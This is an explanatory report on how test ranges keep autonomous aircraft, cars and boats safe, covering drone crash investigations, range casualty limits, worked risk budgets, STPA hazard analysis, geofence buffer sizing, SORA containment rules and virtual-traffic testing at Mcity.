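# Testing autonomous vehicles whose actions are unpredictable: infrastructure for safe evaluation

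## What makes autonomous vehicles hard to test safely

An autonomous vehicle is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle that chooses its own actions during a test, without continuous human control. A person may give it a goal, such as delivering a parcel to a certain yard or searching a stretch of water, but the software chooses the route, the speed and how to respond to whatever it meets on the way. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) emphasizes that last ability, defining an autonomous system as a physical system that can devise a suitable course of action in circumstances nobody anticipated. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine, and artificial intelligence as one means of carrying out the task. A vehicle that runs entirely on hand-written rules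 can therefore be autonomous, and it can still surprise its makers.

Developers usually test unpredictable autonomous vehicles outdoors on a test range, an area of land, sea or airspace with controlled access and equipment to track, supervise and stop what moves there. One example is the Pendleton UAS (unmanned aircraft system) Test Range in Oregon. The FAA's *Amazon Prime Air Amendment to Operations Specifications (OpSpecs)* (2025), a draft environmental review by the US aviation regulator, covers testing and training there with the MK30, Amazon's six-propeller delivery drone. Range safety is the function, independent of the vehicle's developers, that protects people and property during a test. Its staff assess who could get hurt if the vehicle does not do its job, while the developers assess whether it does.

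Test ranges used to rely on a planned path or a human operator to keep tests safe. A missile flew a planned trajectory, so the range could clear the ground beneath it and treat any departure from the plan as a fault. A crewed or remotely piloted aircraft had an operator, whom the range could tell by radio to turn back. An autonomous vehicle may have no operator, and it may have no fixed path either, since leaving the expected route can be the behaviour under test. In the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a committee advising the Department of the Air Force (DAF) judged that a test process centred on comparing expected with actual performance had served most Air Force weapons well for some 70 years but fails for AI. The test team also cannot script the vehicle's surroundings accurately, so Lutz and colleagues expect its behaviour in live tests to be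 chaotic at times, depending on what it perceives.

### Where the surprises come from

The best-known source of unpredictability is software that developers train on examples instead of writing rule by rule. In a hypothetical case from the Department of Defense, a vision component that appears to recognise stop signs may be responding to a certain shade of red, so the vehicle stops for anything of that colour. Reading the code would not reveal this, because the pattern depends on the training data.

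An autopilot that passes a difficult test can still fail an easier version of it, such as one where another car is further away. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) ran eight openly available autopilots through harder and easier versions of merges, lane changes and two kinds of intersection. Four of the autopilots consisted of separate modules, and the other four were "end-to-end" AI systems, in which a learned model handles most of the steps between sensing and driving. All four AI systems failed easier cases after passing harder ones in one or two of the four scenario types, in 1.7% to 7.3% of the test cases. Among the modular autopilots, only Apollo did so, in 3.9% of its lane-change cases. Test teams therefore can't safely assume that passing the worst case covers all the milder ones.

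In seven of the eight systems, braking from a given speed depended on how the vehicle had reached that speed. Apollo, a modular system, needed 26 metres more to stop when it started braking at 27.5 metres per second (99 km/h) than when it passed through 27.5 while already braking from 30. For Autoware, also modular, the difference was 22 metres. A stopping distance measured in one run may therefore be badly wrong for the next, even in systems without an end-to-end learned model.

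Other agents multiply the number of possible situations. In one of the merge tests by Li and colleagues, an AI autopilot pulled out ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second car, 45 metres away, the autopilot waited for both to pass. The wait did no harm, but the second car should have made no difference because it was behind the first.

At Pendleton on 21 February 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone crashed after reacting to another drone during a test. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), Amazon was testing the MK30's emergency landing function and had placed a cart in the delivery area as an obstacle. While the MK30 hovered above, an employee flew a commercial drone over it. The MK30 detected the drone, descended, struck the cart and came to a stop on the ground. It then made an unplanned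 vertical climb, started to oscillate and crashed. Nobody was hurt, and the operator reported no earlier mechanical failure. The test team had arranged both the drone and the cart. Moving away from the drone and avoiding the cart were each sensible responses, but the aircraft failed when it had to do both.

A vehicle can also act reasonably on a false sensor reading. In December 2024, two MK30 drones at Pendleton cut power to all their propellers in mid-air, one at 217 feet (66 metres) and the other, four minutes later, at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says that faulty readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, led the software to register a landing, after which the propellers are supposed to stop.

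There is good evidence that a software update caused the faulty altitude readings, but it is doubtful that rain contributed. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the update had left the sensors more easily confused by rain. But according to the NTSB's final report, cited in FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, there was no rain in the area that day. The probable cause in the NTSB record, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update, with no mention of rain.

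The remaining source of surprises is frequent software changes, such as that update. The National Academies committee said that AI models in use will certainly meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. Its remedy is to monitor, retrain and redeploy them continually. The remedy is sound, but earlier test results apply only partly to each new version.

New software contributed to the loss of a much larger aircraft, the YFQ-42A, which crashed shortly after takeoff on 6 April 2026. General Atomics is developing this uncrewed combat aircraft to work with crewed ones, and it had first flown in August 2025. The company attributed the crash to the autopilot's calculation of weight and centre of gravity, as Ryan reported in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*. The autopilot was a new design for this prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics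 President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Flights resumed after software changes, which also needed testing.

Some vehicles' software may change without a developer's involvement. The Department of Defense describes a hypothetical ground vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces, a change testers might barely notice. In 2025 the department considered such learning during use not yet widespread, but warned that any test of such a vehicle shows only how it behaves at the time.

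### Testing without the operator's protection

Proving a system safe means proving that hazards do not exist, which is far harder than proving that something does exist, according to Section 4.2.5 of the Pentagon's guidebook. Autonomy also removes the human operator, whom the Pentagon calls an "independent layer of safety mitigation".

A pilot can check an autopilot independently, using their own eyes and judgement. If the instruments indicate a landing but the pilot can see the ground 200 feet below, the pilot does not switch off the engines. No such check intervened in the MK30 crashes of December 2024, and Bloomberg reported that the drone also lacked a backup sensor that the previous model had carried. But the department acknowledges that even with highly trained people in control, its accidents cost millions of dollars and kill several people every year. Autonomy moves the responsibility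 for preventing accidents from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester, who have to build into a machine what operators spend years learning.

According to the same section, testing may often have to take place before anyone fully understands the hazards. Range staff would like a complete list of hazards before they approve a test, but the test is one of the main ways to find them. Analysis and simulation can identify only some of the hazards beforehand because, by the department's estimate, the combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and other conditions that an autonomous system may meet could easily run to billions or trillions.

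The department also warns against "fly-fix-fly", the practice of repairing safety failures only after they occur, and against adding safety monitors late in development. This is good advice for failures that a developer could have foreseen. Some fly-fix-fly is probably unavoidable for failures that nobody could have foreseen. The YFQ-42A programme, for example, changed its software after a crash and then resumed flying. The range can make sure that such failures hurt nobody.

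### Bounding the result

Test designers should therefore assume that the vehicle will act badly at some point, and arrange the test so that the harm stays within a limit set beforehand. Range safety staff can then work from physical facts that hold whatever the software does. They don't have to predict which misbehaviour will occur or rely on a low estimate of its probability, which is hard to support because there is little data on a new vehicle.

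The NTSB gives the MK30's maximum weight as 82 pounds, or 37 kilograms. If it falls from 66 metres, the height of the first December 2024 crash, it can gain at most 37 × 9.8 × 66, or about 24,000 joules, from gravity. That is roughly the energy of a 1.5-tonne car moving at 20 km/h, and enough to kill someone. The aircraft cruises at up to 73 miles per hour, according to FLYING, or about 33 metres per second, so it can travel about 330 metres in ten seconds of level cruise in still air. Both figures are the same whether a lidar error, a cart or a bad calculation caused the problem. If the range keeps people out of the area the aircraft can reach before something stops it, engineers can look for the cause afterwards.

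This is a pessimistic way to plan, and it requires more space and makes tests less realistic. Those drawbacks are easier to accept when nobody is on board. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that military test safety policy reflect the different risk to human life in uncrewed systems, while noting that a failure can still be expensive. A range may reasonably accept the loss of the vehicle, but not harm to people on the ground, including the test team.

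The accidents are consistent with the principle. The YFQ-42A crashed near Gray Butte Airport in California, which its maker uses as its own flight-test centre. The company said its safety systems and emergency procedures had worked as planned, the Turkish newspaper Sözcü reported in *ABD'nin harp uçağı elinde patladı! Hava savaşında dengeleri değiştirecekti* (2026). Neither that crash nor the three MK30 crashes at Pendleton injured anyone, but four aircraft are too few to establish a rate, and luck may have played a part.

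A test can be safe in this sense even if the vehicle is not. If the consequences are bounded, the range will keep harm below the limit even when the vehicle behaves as badly as it can. Calling the vehicle safe to field is a different claim, that it will seldom act badly among people who have not agreed to be near it. A long series of harmless tests supports the first claim much better than the second, because a test can be harmless even if the vehicle does nothing right.

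Li and colleagues use a merge to show how a vehicle can pass a test without responding to other traffic. The test vehicle and another car approach the merge point at the same constant speed. They can collide only if both are within some distance *d* of that point at the same time, so their starting distances from it must differ by no more than 2*d*. If *d* is 5 metres, any difference above 10 metres produces a pass, even for a vehicle that ignores the other car.

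In October 2025, two MK30 delivery drones, a model already in commercial service, hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, while a construction worker was operating it, FLYING reported. Unlike the operator of a test range, a delivery service can't control who is near its drones.

To hold the harm within its limit, a range uses several layers, because any one of them may fail. They run from what is in place before the vehicle moves to what remains when everything else has gone wrong:

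1. Distance from people leaves the vehicle, or its wreckage, with nobody to hit.
2. Simulated hazards take the place of solid ones, so that a misjudged obstacle does not cause a real collision like the one with the cart at Pendleton.
3. Tracking that does not rely on the vehicle's own navigation tells the range where the vehicle actually is.
4. An automatic monitor compares the vehicle's state or commands with fixed limits and steps in when the vehicle exceeds one, as in TACE, the test system that Lutz and colleagues describe.
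5. Human takeover covers situations for which nobody wrote a limit, provided that the person watching notices in time, a layer that matters to the 2024 collision of a drone boat in Baltimore.
6. A stop removes propulsion, applies the brakes or deliberately ends the flight, so that the vehicle comes to rest inside the area that the range has cleared.

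## Setting the limit of harm and sizing the test area

Before a test team can work out how far people must stay from an autonomous vehicle, someone has to decide how much risk to those people is tolerable. Test ranges usually state this limit in expected casualties, the average number of people seriously hurt or killed per test. Analysts compute it from probabilities and the number of people exposed. A figure of 0.001 can mean one casualty in every thousand tests, or one accident with ten casualties in every ten thousand tests.

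US military test ranges set common safety standards through the Range Commanders Council. The council generally counts an injury as a casualty if it rates 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a six-point medical scale. It therefore does not count bruises and small cuts.

### Limits for the public and for test staff

*Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Range Commanders Council standard 323, 2018) covers test drones. Under this standard, a range commander can accept a flight on one of three grounds. The first is that the flight stays over unpopulated land, so the public faces no risk. The second is that the expected number of casualties is below one per million flight hours. The third is a qualitative judgement, which the commander may use when data is too scarce to estimate casualties or the range cannot fully contain the hazard. The council tells ranges to avoid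 tests that rely on this third ground unless there is a compelling need for the results. In every case, the risk must be no greater than that of testing a piloted aircraft.

Rockets, missiles and artillery come under standard 321, the Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023). It excludes drones, but it is still useful to people who test them, because standard 323 has no separate limit for test staff and standard 321 does. Its limits for a single mission, in chances or expected casualties per million, are:

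| Who is exposed | Limit for any one person | Limit for the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 1 | 100 |
| Staff essential to the mission | 10 | 300 |
| Staff working on neighbouring operations | 10 | 200 |

A range needs both an individual limit and a group limit. The individual limit protects someone who lives right beside the fence and would otherwise bear most of the risk. A group limit is also needed because tiny risks to each resident can add up across a town with many residents.

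Test staff may bear ten times the individual risk allowed for the public because they have chosen the work. The council compares their risk with that of other high-risk occupations, and the public's risk with others that people do not choose, such as risks from regulated industries. The figures are partly a matter of custom. Keese and Barton noted in *Risk Assessment and Its Application to Flight Safety Analysis* that Sandia National Laboratories had long used one in a million as the maximum casualty probability for people not taking part in its hazardous tests.

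For space launches, the FAA applies the same limits as the council to the public and to neighbouring staff. The FAA's limits are in title 14, section 450.101 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Safety criteria*). They legally bind launch operators, whereas the council's standards are advisory until a range writes them into its own rules.

One launch may thus expose the public to 100 times the risk of one drone flight hour, though launches are rarer. For ranges that track annual risk, the council recommends a yearly cap for the public of 3,000 expected casualties per million. Thirty launches at the full launch limit would reach that cap, as would 3,000 drone flight hours at the full drone limit. Neither standard has a figure for ground vehicles or boats, so a range that tests them has to adapt one of these limits and justify the choice.

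The range commander, or an official the commander appoints, signs to accept the risk. Under both standards, the commander may accept a risk above the limit if the mission warrants it. The commander must then understand the extra risk and the benefit of taking it, and record the decision in a formal waiver, preferably before the test. For drones, the Range Commanders Council also wants named safety monitors with the power to halt a test that exceeds a safety limit.

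Developers supply much of the evidence the commander uses to decide. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Updated MOD Policy for TERP Ranges* (2026) makes the authority that commissions a test responsible for giving the range operator all relevant safety data, and a competent authority must certify that the data is valid. For launches, the FAA requires a safety official who can examine every part of the operation and has direct access to the mission director. The director must ensure that all of the official's concerns are addressed. Separating safety oversight from development is particularly useful for an autonomous vehicle, because its developers know the software best but are also the most likely to trust it.

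### A worked risk budget

An analyst can turn a limit into a budget by multiplying four numbers:

*expected casualties = chance of bad behaviour × chance that the safeguards fail × casualty area × people per unit of area*

A vehicle's casualty area is the patch of ground where it would seriously hurt anyone standing there when it came down. For example, a drone might have a casualty area of 10 square metres, and the land around the test area that the range has cleared might have 100 people per square kilometre, or one per 10,000 square metres. If the drone escapes, meaning that it comes down outside the cleared area, it seriously hurts 10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.001 people on average.

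Suppose a drone that leaves the test area causes 0.001 casualties on average. If the team assumes the drone will try to leave on every flight, and the safeguards together fail once in 1,000 times, the expected casualties are 1 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one per million flights. If the team instead has no safeguards and trusts an unproven estimate that only 1 percent of flights will go wrong, the expected casualties are 0.01 × 1 × 0.001, or one per 100,000 flights, which is ten times as many.

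Only the risk figure without safeguards depends on how often the drone misbehaves. If it misbehaves on 20 percent of flights instead of the estimated 1 percent, that risk rises to 200 in a million. The figure with safeguards stays the same because it already assumes the drone misbehaves on every flight. About 300 flights in a row without an escape attempt would support the 1 percent estimate with 95 percent confidence, but a software update, like the one behind the MK30 crashes of December 2024, would put that evidence in doubt. Safeguards are simpler and need not change with every update, so a team has a better chance of proving its one-in-1,000 figure for them, though it still has to do so.

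Even a team with good safeguards should leave the 1 percent out of its risk calculation, rather than multiply it in and announce a risk of one in 100 million. Nobody knows whether the 1 percent is right, and the flight can be acceptable without it.

The example falls slightly short of standard 323, which measures risk per flight hour. At 20 minutes per flight, three flights make an hour, so the total is three in a million per hour. A site with 10 people per square kilometre would reduce this to 0.3 in a million. The calculation also assumes that the drone heads for the boundary only once per flight. If it does so ten times, the safeguards have ten chances to fail and the risk rises about tenfold. Ending the flight after the first intervention removes this problem and lets the engineers investigate what happened.

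Individual risk is rarely the tighter limit in such a case. If an escaped drone is equally likely to come down anywhere in 10 square kilometres, its chance of hitting a particular person in the open is 10 square metres out of 10 million, or one in a million. The safeguards reduce this to one in a billion.

Crowds are a bigger worry because average population density doesn't show where they gather. Over an open-air concert with one person per square metre, the same drone would hit ten people. The Range Commanders Council therefore tells ranges to choose routes away from towns, schools, hospitals and stadiums, especially during take-off, landing and unusual manoeuvres.

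The FAA's measure of conditional expected casualties for launches suits unpredictable vehicles well. *FAA Protection Criteria for FSSystems and Abort* explains that it is the number of casualties to expect if the dangerous event happens, so a low estimate of the event's probability cannot reduce it. A launch operator can satisfy the rule on high-consequence events by showing that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 conditional expected casualties in areas outside its control. The drone in the example is exactly at that limit. An operator that cannot show this must be able to abort the flight or must have demonstrated enough reliability, which a new autonomous vehicle can hardly have done. If the operator relies on aborting the flight and the figure is above 0.01, the abort system must meet the stricter of two sets of requirements. The example drone would exceed 0.01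 at more than 1,000 people per square kilometre. These rules do not bind drone testers, but a test team would do well to report both conditional and ordinary expected casualties.

All these figures are rough. For rocket launches, the Range Commanders Council says that a 90 percent confidence interval around the computed risk can span several orders of magnitude. It lets analysts skip the uncertainty analysis only when the computed risk is below a third of the group limit. A drone team could reasonably use the same margin and aim for a third of a casualty per million flight hours.

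### Finding the ways a test can go wrong

The budget is valid only if the fault that makes the vehicle misbehave doesn't also disable the safeguards. To check this, a team has to trace who or what controls the vehicle, and with what information. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for doing this, based on the idea that accidents come from unsafe control, which can happen even when every component works as intended.

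*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applied STPA to a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A neural network, trained by trial and error in simulation, would steer a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. The design used run-time assurance, in which a simpler, trusted monitor corrects the commands of a controller that nobody can fully verify. This monitor would keep the wingman clear of the lead and inside a geofence, a boundary defined by coordinates. A second monitor would check limits such as airspeed and hand control to a safety pilot on board if the aircraft exceeded one.

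The analysis begins with five unacceptable losses: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the test's goals. The last is a safety concern because a failed test means another flight, which exposes the pilots to risk again.

The next step is to identify the hazards, the conditions that could lead to a loss. Hobbs and colleagues listed six: the aircraft comes too close to another aircraft or to the terrain, loses control, leaves its permitted airspace, manoeuvres too violently, fails to keep its data, or does not carry out the planned operation. Each hazard then becomes a constraint that forbids it, so "Aircraft exits allowable airspace" becomes "Aircraft shall not depart the allowable airspace."

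The analysts then draw every controller, human or machine, with the commands it sends and the information it receives. For each command they ask when it would be dangerous to send it, when it would be dangerous not to send it, and what would happen if it came too early, came too late or lasted for the wrong length of time. Any dangerous case is an unsafe control action. Four of those that Hobbs and colleagues found show how the method gets from there to a requirement:

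| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The network commands a turn out of the geofence | Its training took no account of safety limits | Penalise such commands in training, or train with the monitor switched on |
| The monitor corrects a command too late | The calculation overruns its time slot | The monitor must finish within part of the slot |
| The monitor sends an unsafe speed command | It uses feet per second where the aircraft expects knots | Both must use the same units |
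| The monitor sends no correction when one is necessary | The crew switched it off, then on again with the aircraft already outside the geofence | The controls must warn the crew before they switch it on |

The first row covers the unpredictable network, and the analysts did not need to know what would make it turn the wrong way. The other three rows cover the safeguard, where a fault is just as dangerous and much easier to overlook.

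The exercise changed the design on paper. It showed that the aircraft needed more feedback signals, for instance so that the crew could see what the network was doing. It also showed that the crew must not start a test point too close to the geofence or the lead aircraft, because a monitor cannot prevent a violation once the aircraft has no room to avoid it.

The diagram also shows a possible common-cause failure, a single fault that disables several safeguards at once. The network, both monitors and the people on board all receive the same stream of position data from the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues linked a loss of GPS to three of the six hazards. Their independent check was the safety pilot, who could look out of the window.

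An uncrewed vehicle has nobody on board who could notice a false position by looking outside. If a false position occurs on one flight in 100 and misleads all the automatic safeguards, they all fail on at least one flight in 100, however reliable each one is otherwise. The expected casualties in the example then rise from one to ten in a million. This is a strong reason for the range to have its own way of locating the vehicle.

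STPA produces no probabilities, so it can't replace the budget. It also depends on people thinking of the right scenarios, and the requirements for Have Leash were at an early stage. The pilot remained responsible for some dangers, such as flying through the lead's jet wash, which the monitor could not recognise. Because the flight test was hypothetical, the analysis cannot show how many real surprises STPA would have caught.

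### How much room the vehicle needs

A geofence that triggers a response exactly at the edge of the cleared area is too late, because the vehicle keeps moving. The space between the point where the response is triggered and the boundary the vehicle must not cross is the buffer. For a ground vehicle it is the sum of three distances:

*buffer = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking deceleration) + position error*

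The delay runs from when the vehicle crosses the trigger line to when it starts to brake, and includes detection, decision and radio transmission. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a total delay of 2 seconds, the vehicle travels 30 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes another 15² ÷ (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres. Adding 2.5 metres for position error gives a buffer of 55 metres.

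The buffer must be calculated from worst-case inputs. If the vehicle can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared during the delay, it covers 36 metres instead of 30 and reaches 21 metres per second. Braking then takes 44 metres, and the buffer grows to about 83 metres. The team can either accept the larger buffer or fit a speed limiter that the autonomous system can't override. On a wet surface that halves the braking deceleration, the original 55-metre buffer grows to about 78 metres.

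The braking figure should also come from a stop system that works independently of the autopilot. A buffer based on the Apollo autopilot's own braking would have to include the extra 26 metres that Li and colleagues measured, plus any further extra distance that nobody had yet found.

An aircraft can't brake to a halt and stay there. It has to come down, and how it comes down determines the buffer. Suppose a drone flies level at 30 metres per second and a height of 120 metres, and the response again takes 2 seconds, during which it travels 60 metres:

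| How the drone comes down | Further distance | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| It glides 10 metres forward for each metre of height | 10 × 120 = 1,200 m | 1,260 m |
| It falls without air resistance | 4.9 s at 30 m/s = about 150 m | about 210 m |
| It sinks at 5 m/s under a parachute in an 8 m/s wind | 24 s at 8 m/s = about 190 m | about 250 m |

Cutting the engine of a winged drone therefore does little to keep it close. The glide lasts about 40 seconds, so an 8 m/s tailwind adds 320 metres. Under the parachute, the drone lands much more gently than in free fall and needs only a little more room, but wind can carry it further. In a 12 m/s wind, its buffer grows to about 350 metres, even if the canopy opens at once. Air resistance reduces the distance a falling drone travels, while a drone that is climbing when it loses power will travel further. None of the three figures includes a position error.

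The buffer surrounds the test area, so it adds more land than its width suggests. If the drone needs a circle with a radius of 500 metres to operate in, a 210-metre buffer brings the total area to about 1.6 square kilometres, and a 1,260-metre buffer brings it to 9.7. At 100 people per square kilometre, about 160 people would have to move in the first case and 970 in the second. Flying lower may be cheaper than moving them, since halving the height takes 600 metres off the glide.

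A boat can brake by reversing its engine, but once stopped, it drifts with the current. A current of 1 metre per second would carry it 1.2 kilometres in the 20 minutes that a recovery crew might need to reach it. The test range has to be large enough for both the stopping distance and this drift.

Some vehicles need no trigger because they lack the energy to carry any hazard out of the cleared area. The eCFR calls this physical containment. A slow ground robot in a large fenced field may qualify. The drone in the example would not, because it can fly 18 kilometres on ten minutes of battery at 30 metres per second. A team could still charge the battery only as much as the test requires, to limit how far the drone can go if every other safeguard fails.

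For launches, the FAA also requires abort limits to allow for the delay, including its uncertainty, and for the possible loss of tracking data. Both points apply to any autonomous vehicle. If the delay averages 2 seconds but the radio sometimes takes 5, the calculation should use 5, which adds 45 metres for the ground vehicle and 90 metres for the drone.

### The land beyond the buffer

Drone developers in Europe who test outside a military range may have to show containment under the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, wrote the method. Under *SORA v2.5 Main Body* (2024), an operator determines which of six assurance levels applies to a flight, and each level comes with a set of safety objectives. According to slides from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, version 2.5 made the ground risk assessment quantitative and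 improved the containment rules.

The assessment starts with the people below the drone. *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class*, an online tool from the regulator CAA Norway, puts a drone up to 3 metres across that flies no faster than 35 metres per second in class 1 over a controlled ground area, which the operator keeps free of uninvolved people. Over land with fewer than 5 people per square kilometre, the same drone is in class 3. Each tenfold increase in density adds one class, so the 100 people per square kilometre in the worked example put it in class 5. Clearing that area of uninvolved people therefore lowers the class by four, before the operator adds any device to the drone.

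The next step covers what happens if the drone leaves its operational volume, the space reserved for the flight. The UK CAA's *COR*, the British regulator's version of the containment rules, has four criteria. The drone must stay in that volume, and the flight must end if the drone leaves it. The operator must define a ground risk buffer, the strip around the volume where a departing drone may come down. At medium and high robustness, the drone must also come down within that buffer.

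Robustness in SORA combines integrity, meaning how good a safeguard is, with assurance, meaning how well the operator has proved it. The UK CAA's integrity requirement for ending the flight is the same at all three levels, but the proof required increases. According to EASA, a declaration by the operator is enough at the low level, while the medium level requires supporting data. A declaration may be enough for an ordinary drone with a long record, but it is weak evidence for a drone being tested because its behaviour is unknown. A team testing such a drone should hold itself to the higher levels even where the rules don't require it.

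The SORA assessment also covers a wide belt outside the buffer, called the adjacent area. CAA Norway's *Containment Calculation* sets its width as the distance the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. For a drone with a top speed of 30 metres per second, that is 5.4 kilometres. The operator enters the area's average population density and the size of any outdoor crowd within 1 kilometre of the operational volume. The tool groups crowds into those of fewer than 40,000 people, 40,000 to 400,000, and more than 400,000.

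The US range standards set no such fixed distance. A range commander asks whether the flight will stay over unpopulated land and, if it might not, how many people it could hurt. SORA's belt is easier to apply and makes an operator consider the nearest town even if the buffer is small. The three-minute figure is a convention, however. If nothing ended its flight, a drone with 20 minutes of battery left could travel 36 kilometres at 30 metres per second, far beyond the belt. Teams that assume bad behaviour should check that distance too.

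### Choosing and closing the site

A good site is large enough for the buffer and has few people around it, but the Range Commanders Council also lists other conditions. Routes should avoid fuel depots, power plants and ammunition stores, where a crash could set off a more serious accident. The range should be able to detect radio interference, which could cut the link to the vehicle. If the link does fail, many drones fly home or to a holding point by themselves, so the team has to verify that this programmed route stays inside the cleared area and does not, for example, cross a road.

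The range then has to keep people out. On land, it can fence or watch the area, and the council requires one or the other before treating the land as unpopulated. UK ranges may also need byelaws, or an Air Danger Area to warn aircraft away. When a contractor runs the range, the UK Ministry of Defence treats the need for either as a reason to consider closer monitoring.

Airspace is harder to close than land. The council's simplest option is exclusive use, which admits only aircraft taking part in the test. If other aircraft share the airspace, the test needs added measures, such as a chase aircraft, bright colours or radar, to make up for the drone's limited ability to see and avoid them. At Edwards Air Force Base, where Hobbs and colleagues placed their hypothetical test, private pilots need permission to enter some areas but can fly through others with no radio contact with the test team,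 so a boundary on the chart does not guarantee that the airspace is empty. Under Standard 323, ranges prepare for an outside aircraft entering the exclusive airspace and for the drone leaving it.

For rockets and missiles, standard 321 also requires a range to keep uninvolved aircraft out of any airspace where the probability of a hit by dangerous debris exceeds one in a million, and to warn ships where that probability exceeds one in 100,000. The range does not proceed if it knows that an aircraft is inside the hazard area.

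Teams testing at sea often have no range of their own and share harbours and coastal waters with other traffic. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations* (2026), guidance issued to its field units on 1 June, notes that the country's waterways have no national test areas for robotic and autonomous systems. Until such areas exist, making the water safe for a test is largely the job of the captain of the port, the Coast Guard officer responsible for a port and the waters around it.

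Operators should notify the captain before any activity begins and have a concept of operations ready to discuss. The Coast Guard suggests that it describe, among other things:

- the vessel's size, speed, endurance, propulsion and sensors
- the place, dates and hours of the operation, and how close it comes to traffic lanes
- how far a person controls the vessel, and how that person would intervene
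- what happens if communications or propulsion fail, and who can recover the vessel
- the operators' training, and an explanation of how they will follow the international rules for preventing collisions

A range operator would ask for much of this anyway. The captain of the port can then broadcast a notice to mariners, inform the harbour safety committee, or set up a temporary safety zone that keeps other vessels away. If the risks are unclear, the captain can restrict the operation until someone has evaluated them.

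The guidance is not a rule and creates no legal duty to give notice, although an operator who gives none risks an order to stop. No regulations specifically address autonomous technology on vessels that the Coast Guard does not inspect. The guidance also excludes public vessels, so it does not cover a boat that the Navy owns and tests itself, but it may cover a similar boat that still belongs to its manufacturer.

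A month later, the Coast Guard reminded operators of the procedure after finding several unmanned vessels operating in and near the approaches to major West Coast ports without coordinating with the captains of the port, according to Marine Technology News' *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* (2026), published on 1 July. The notice strongly recommends that operators notify the captain as early as practicable, contact the nearest command centre and provide the information listed in the June guidance. The Coast Guard's Los Angeles/Long Beach sector issued the notice, which is informational only, according to the text in Professional Mariner's *Safety alert*.

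The notice names no operators and mentions no collision, so it is evidence of poor coordination but not of harm. Poor coordination is still a risk, because if ship's pilots and the captain of the port don't know about a test, the pilots can't keep clear of it and the captain can't create a safety zone. Even when a test is well publicised, some people will miss the announcement, such as a weekend sailor with the radio off. The team therefore needs its own lookouts on the water and a rule for stopping the test when someone enters the area.

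## Replacing real hazards with simulated and soft ones

Once a range keeps outsiders away, the people and objects still at risk are mostly those the test requires, such as another car, a pedestrian or an obstacle. Test teams can replace many of them with something harmless. *The DARPA CODE White Force Network* (Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim, 2017) gives the example of an autonomous aircraft that has to see and avoid a college student in a hang glider, and asks whether the test should use an actual student. It clearly should not, but every substitute removes something from the test.

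### Virtual traffic around a real vehicle

Live-virtual-constructive testing combines real vehicles, human-operated simulators and computer-generated entities in one scenario. The vehicle under test physically drives or flies, but most of what it has to avoid is simulated.

Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track in Ann Arbor, began using a system of this sort in June 2017. The track covers 32 acres (13 hectares) and has about 8 kilometres of traffic lanes. Henry Liu and Yiheng Feng, who worked on the system, explained it in IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Cars Learn About Road Hazards Through Augmented Reality*. It ran in a loop:

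1. The test car broadcast its position, speed, acceleration and heading ten times a second.
2. Roadside radios passed these messages to a traffic simulator, which moved a copy of the car around a map of the track.
3. The simulator moved virtual vehicles around the copy, and kept its traffic lights in step with the real ones.
4. The roadside radios broadcast the virtual vehicles' positions and speeds, also ten times a second.
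5. The car's control software treated the virtual vehicles as real and responded to them, which changed the next message it sent.

Small GPS and map errors could put the car's simulated copy beside the simulated road, so a separate algorithm moved it back on. When the car stopped, its GPS reading kept drifting, and the simulator had to lock the copy in place. The update rate also limits how accurately the copy tracks the car, since a car at 15 metres per second travels 1.5 metres between messages.

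Liu and Feng built two scenarios. In one, a virtual train approached a mock rail crossing, and the test car had to stop and wait for it. In the other, a virtual car ran a red light. The computer could control the virtual car's timing more precisely than a professional driver could control a real car's, and a mistake by the test car could not injure anyone in the other car.

According to Mcity (2026), researchers elsewhere have been able to use the track remotely since October 2024, and a free digital twin, a virtual copy of the track that exchanges data with the real one, followed in December. In the first remote trial, planning software at Purdue University, about 250 miles (400 kilometres) away, steered a real car among virtual ones. Mcity described the delays as "on the edge of acceptable". The Autopian's *How Michigan's State-of-the-Art Facility Lets You Test Real Autonomous Car Remotely*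 reports a claimed delay of about 9 milliseconds for the track's 5G link, in which time a car at 15 metres per second moves only 14 centimetres. If that figure is right, the link would account for little of the total delay.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used the track to test a version of the Autoware autopilot. They first ran about 3,500 laps entirely in simulation, with virtual drivers who made dangerous moves far more often than real drivers do. To correct for this, they gave each crash less weight. For example, if the simulator makes red-light running 100 times as common as it really is, each resulting crash counts as a hundredth of a crash. The team estimated one crash per 330 miles (530 kilometres), about 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver.

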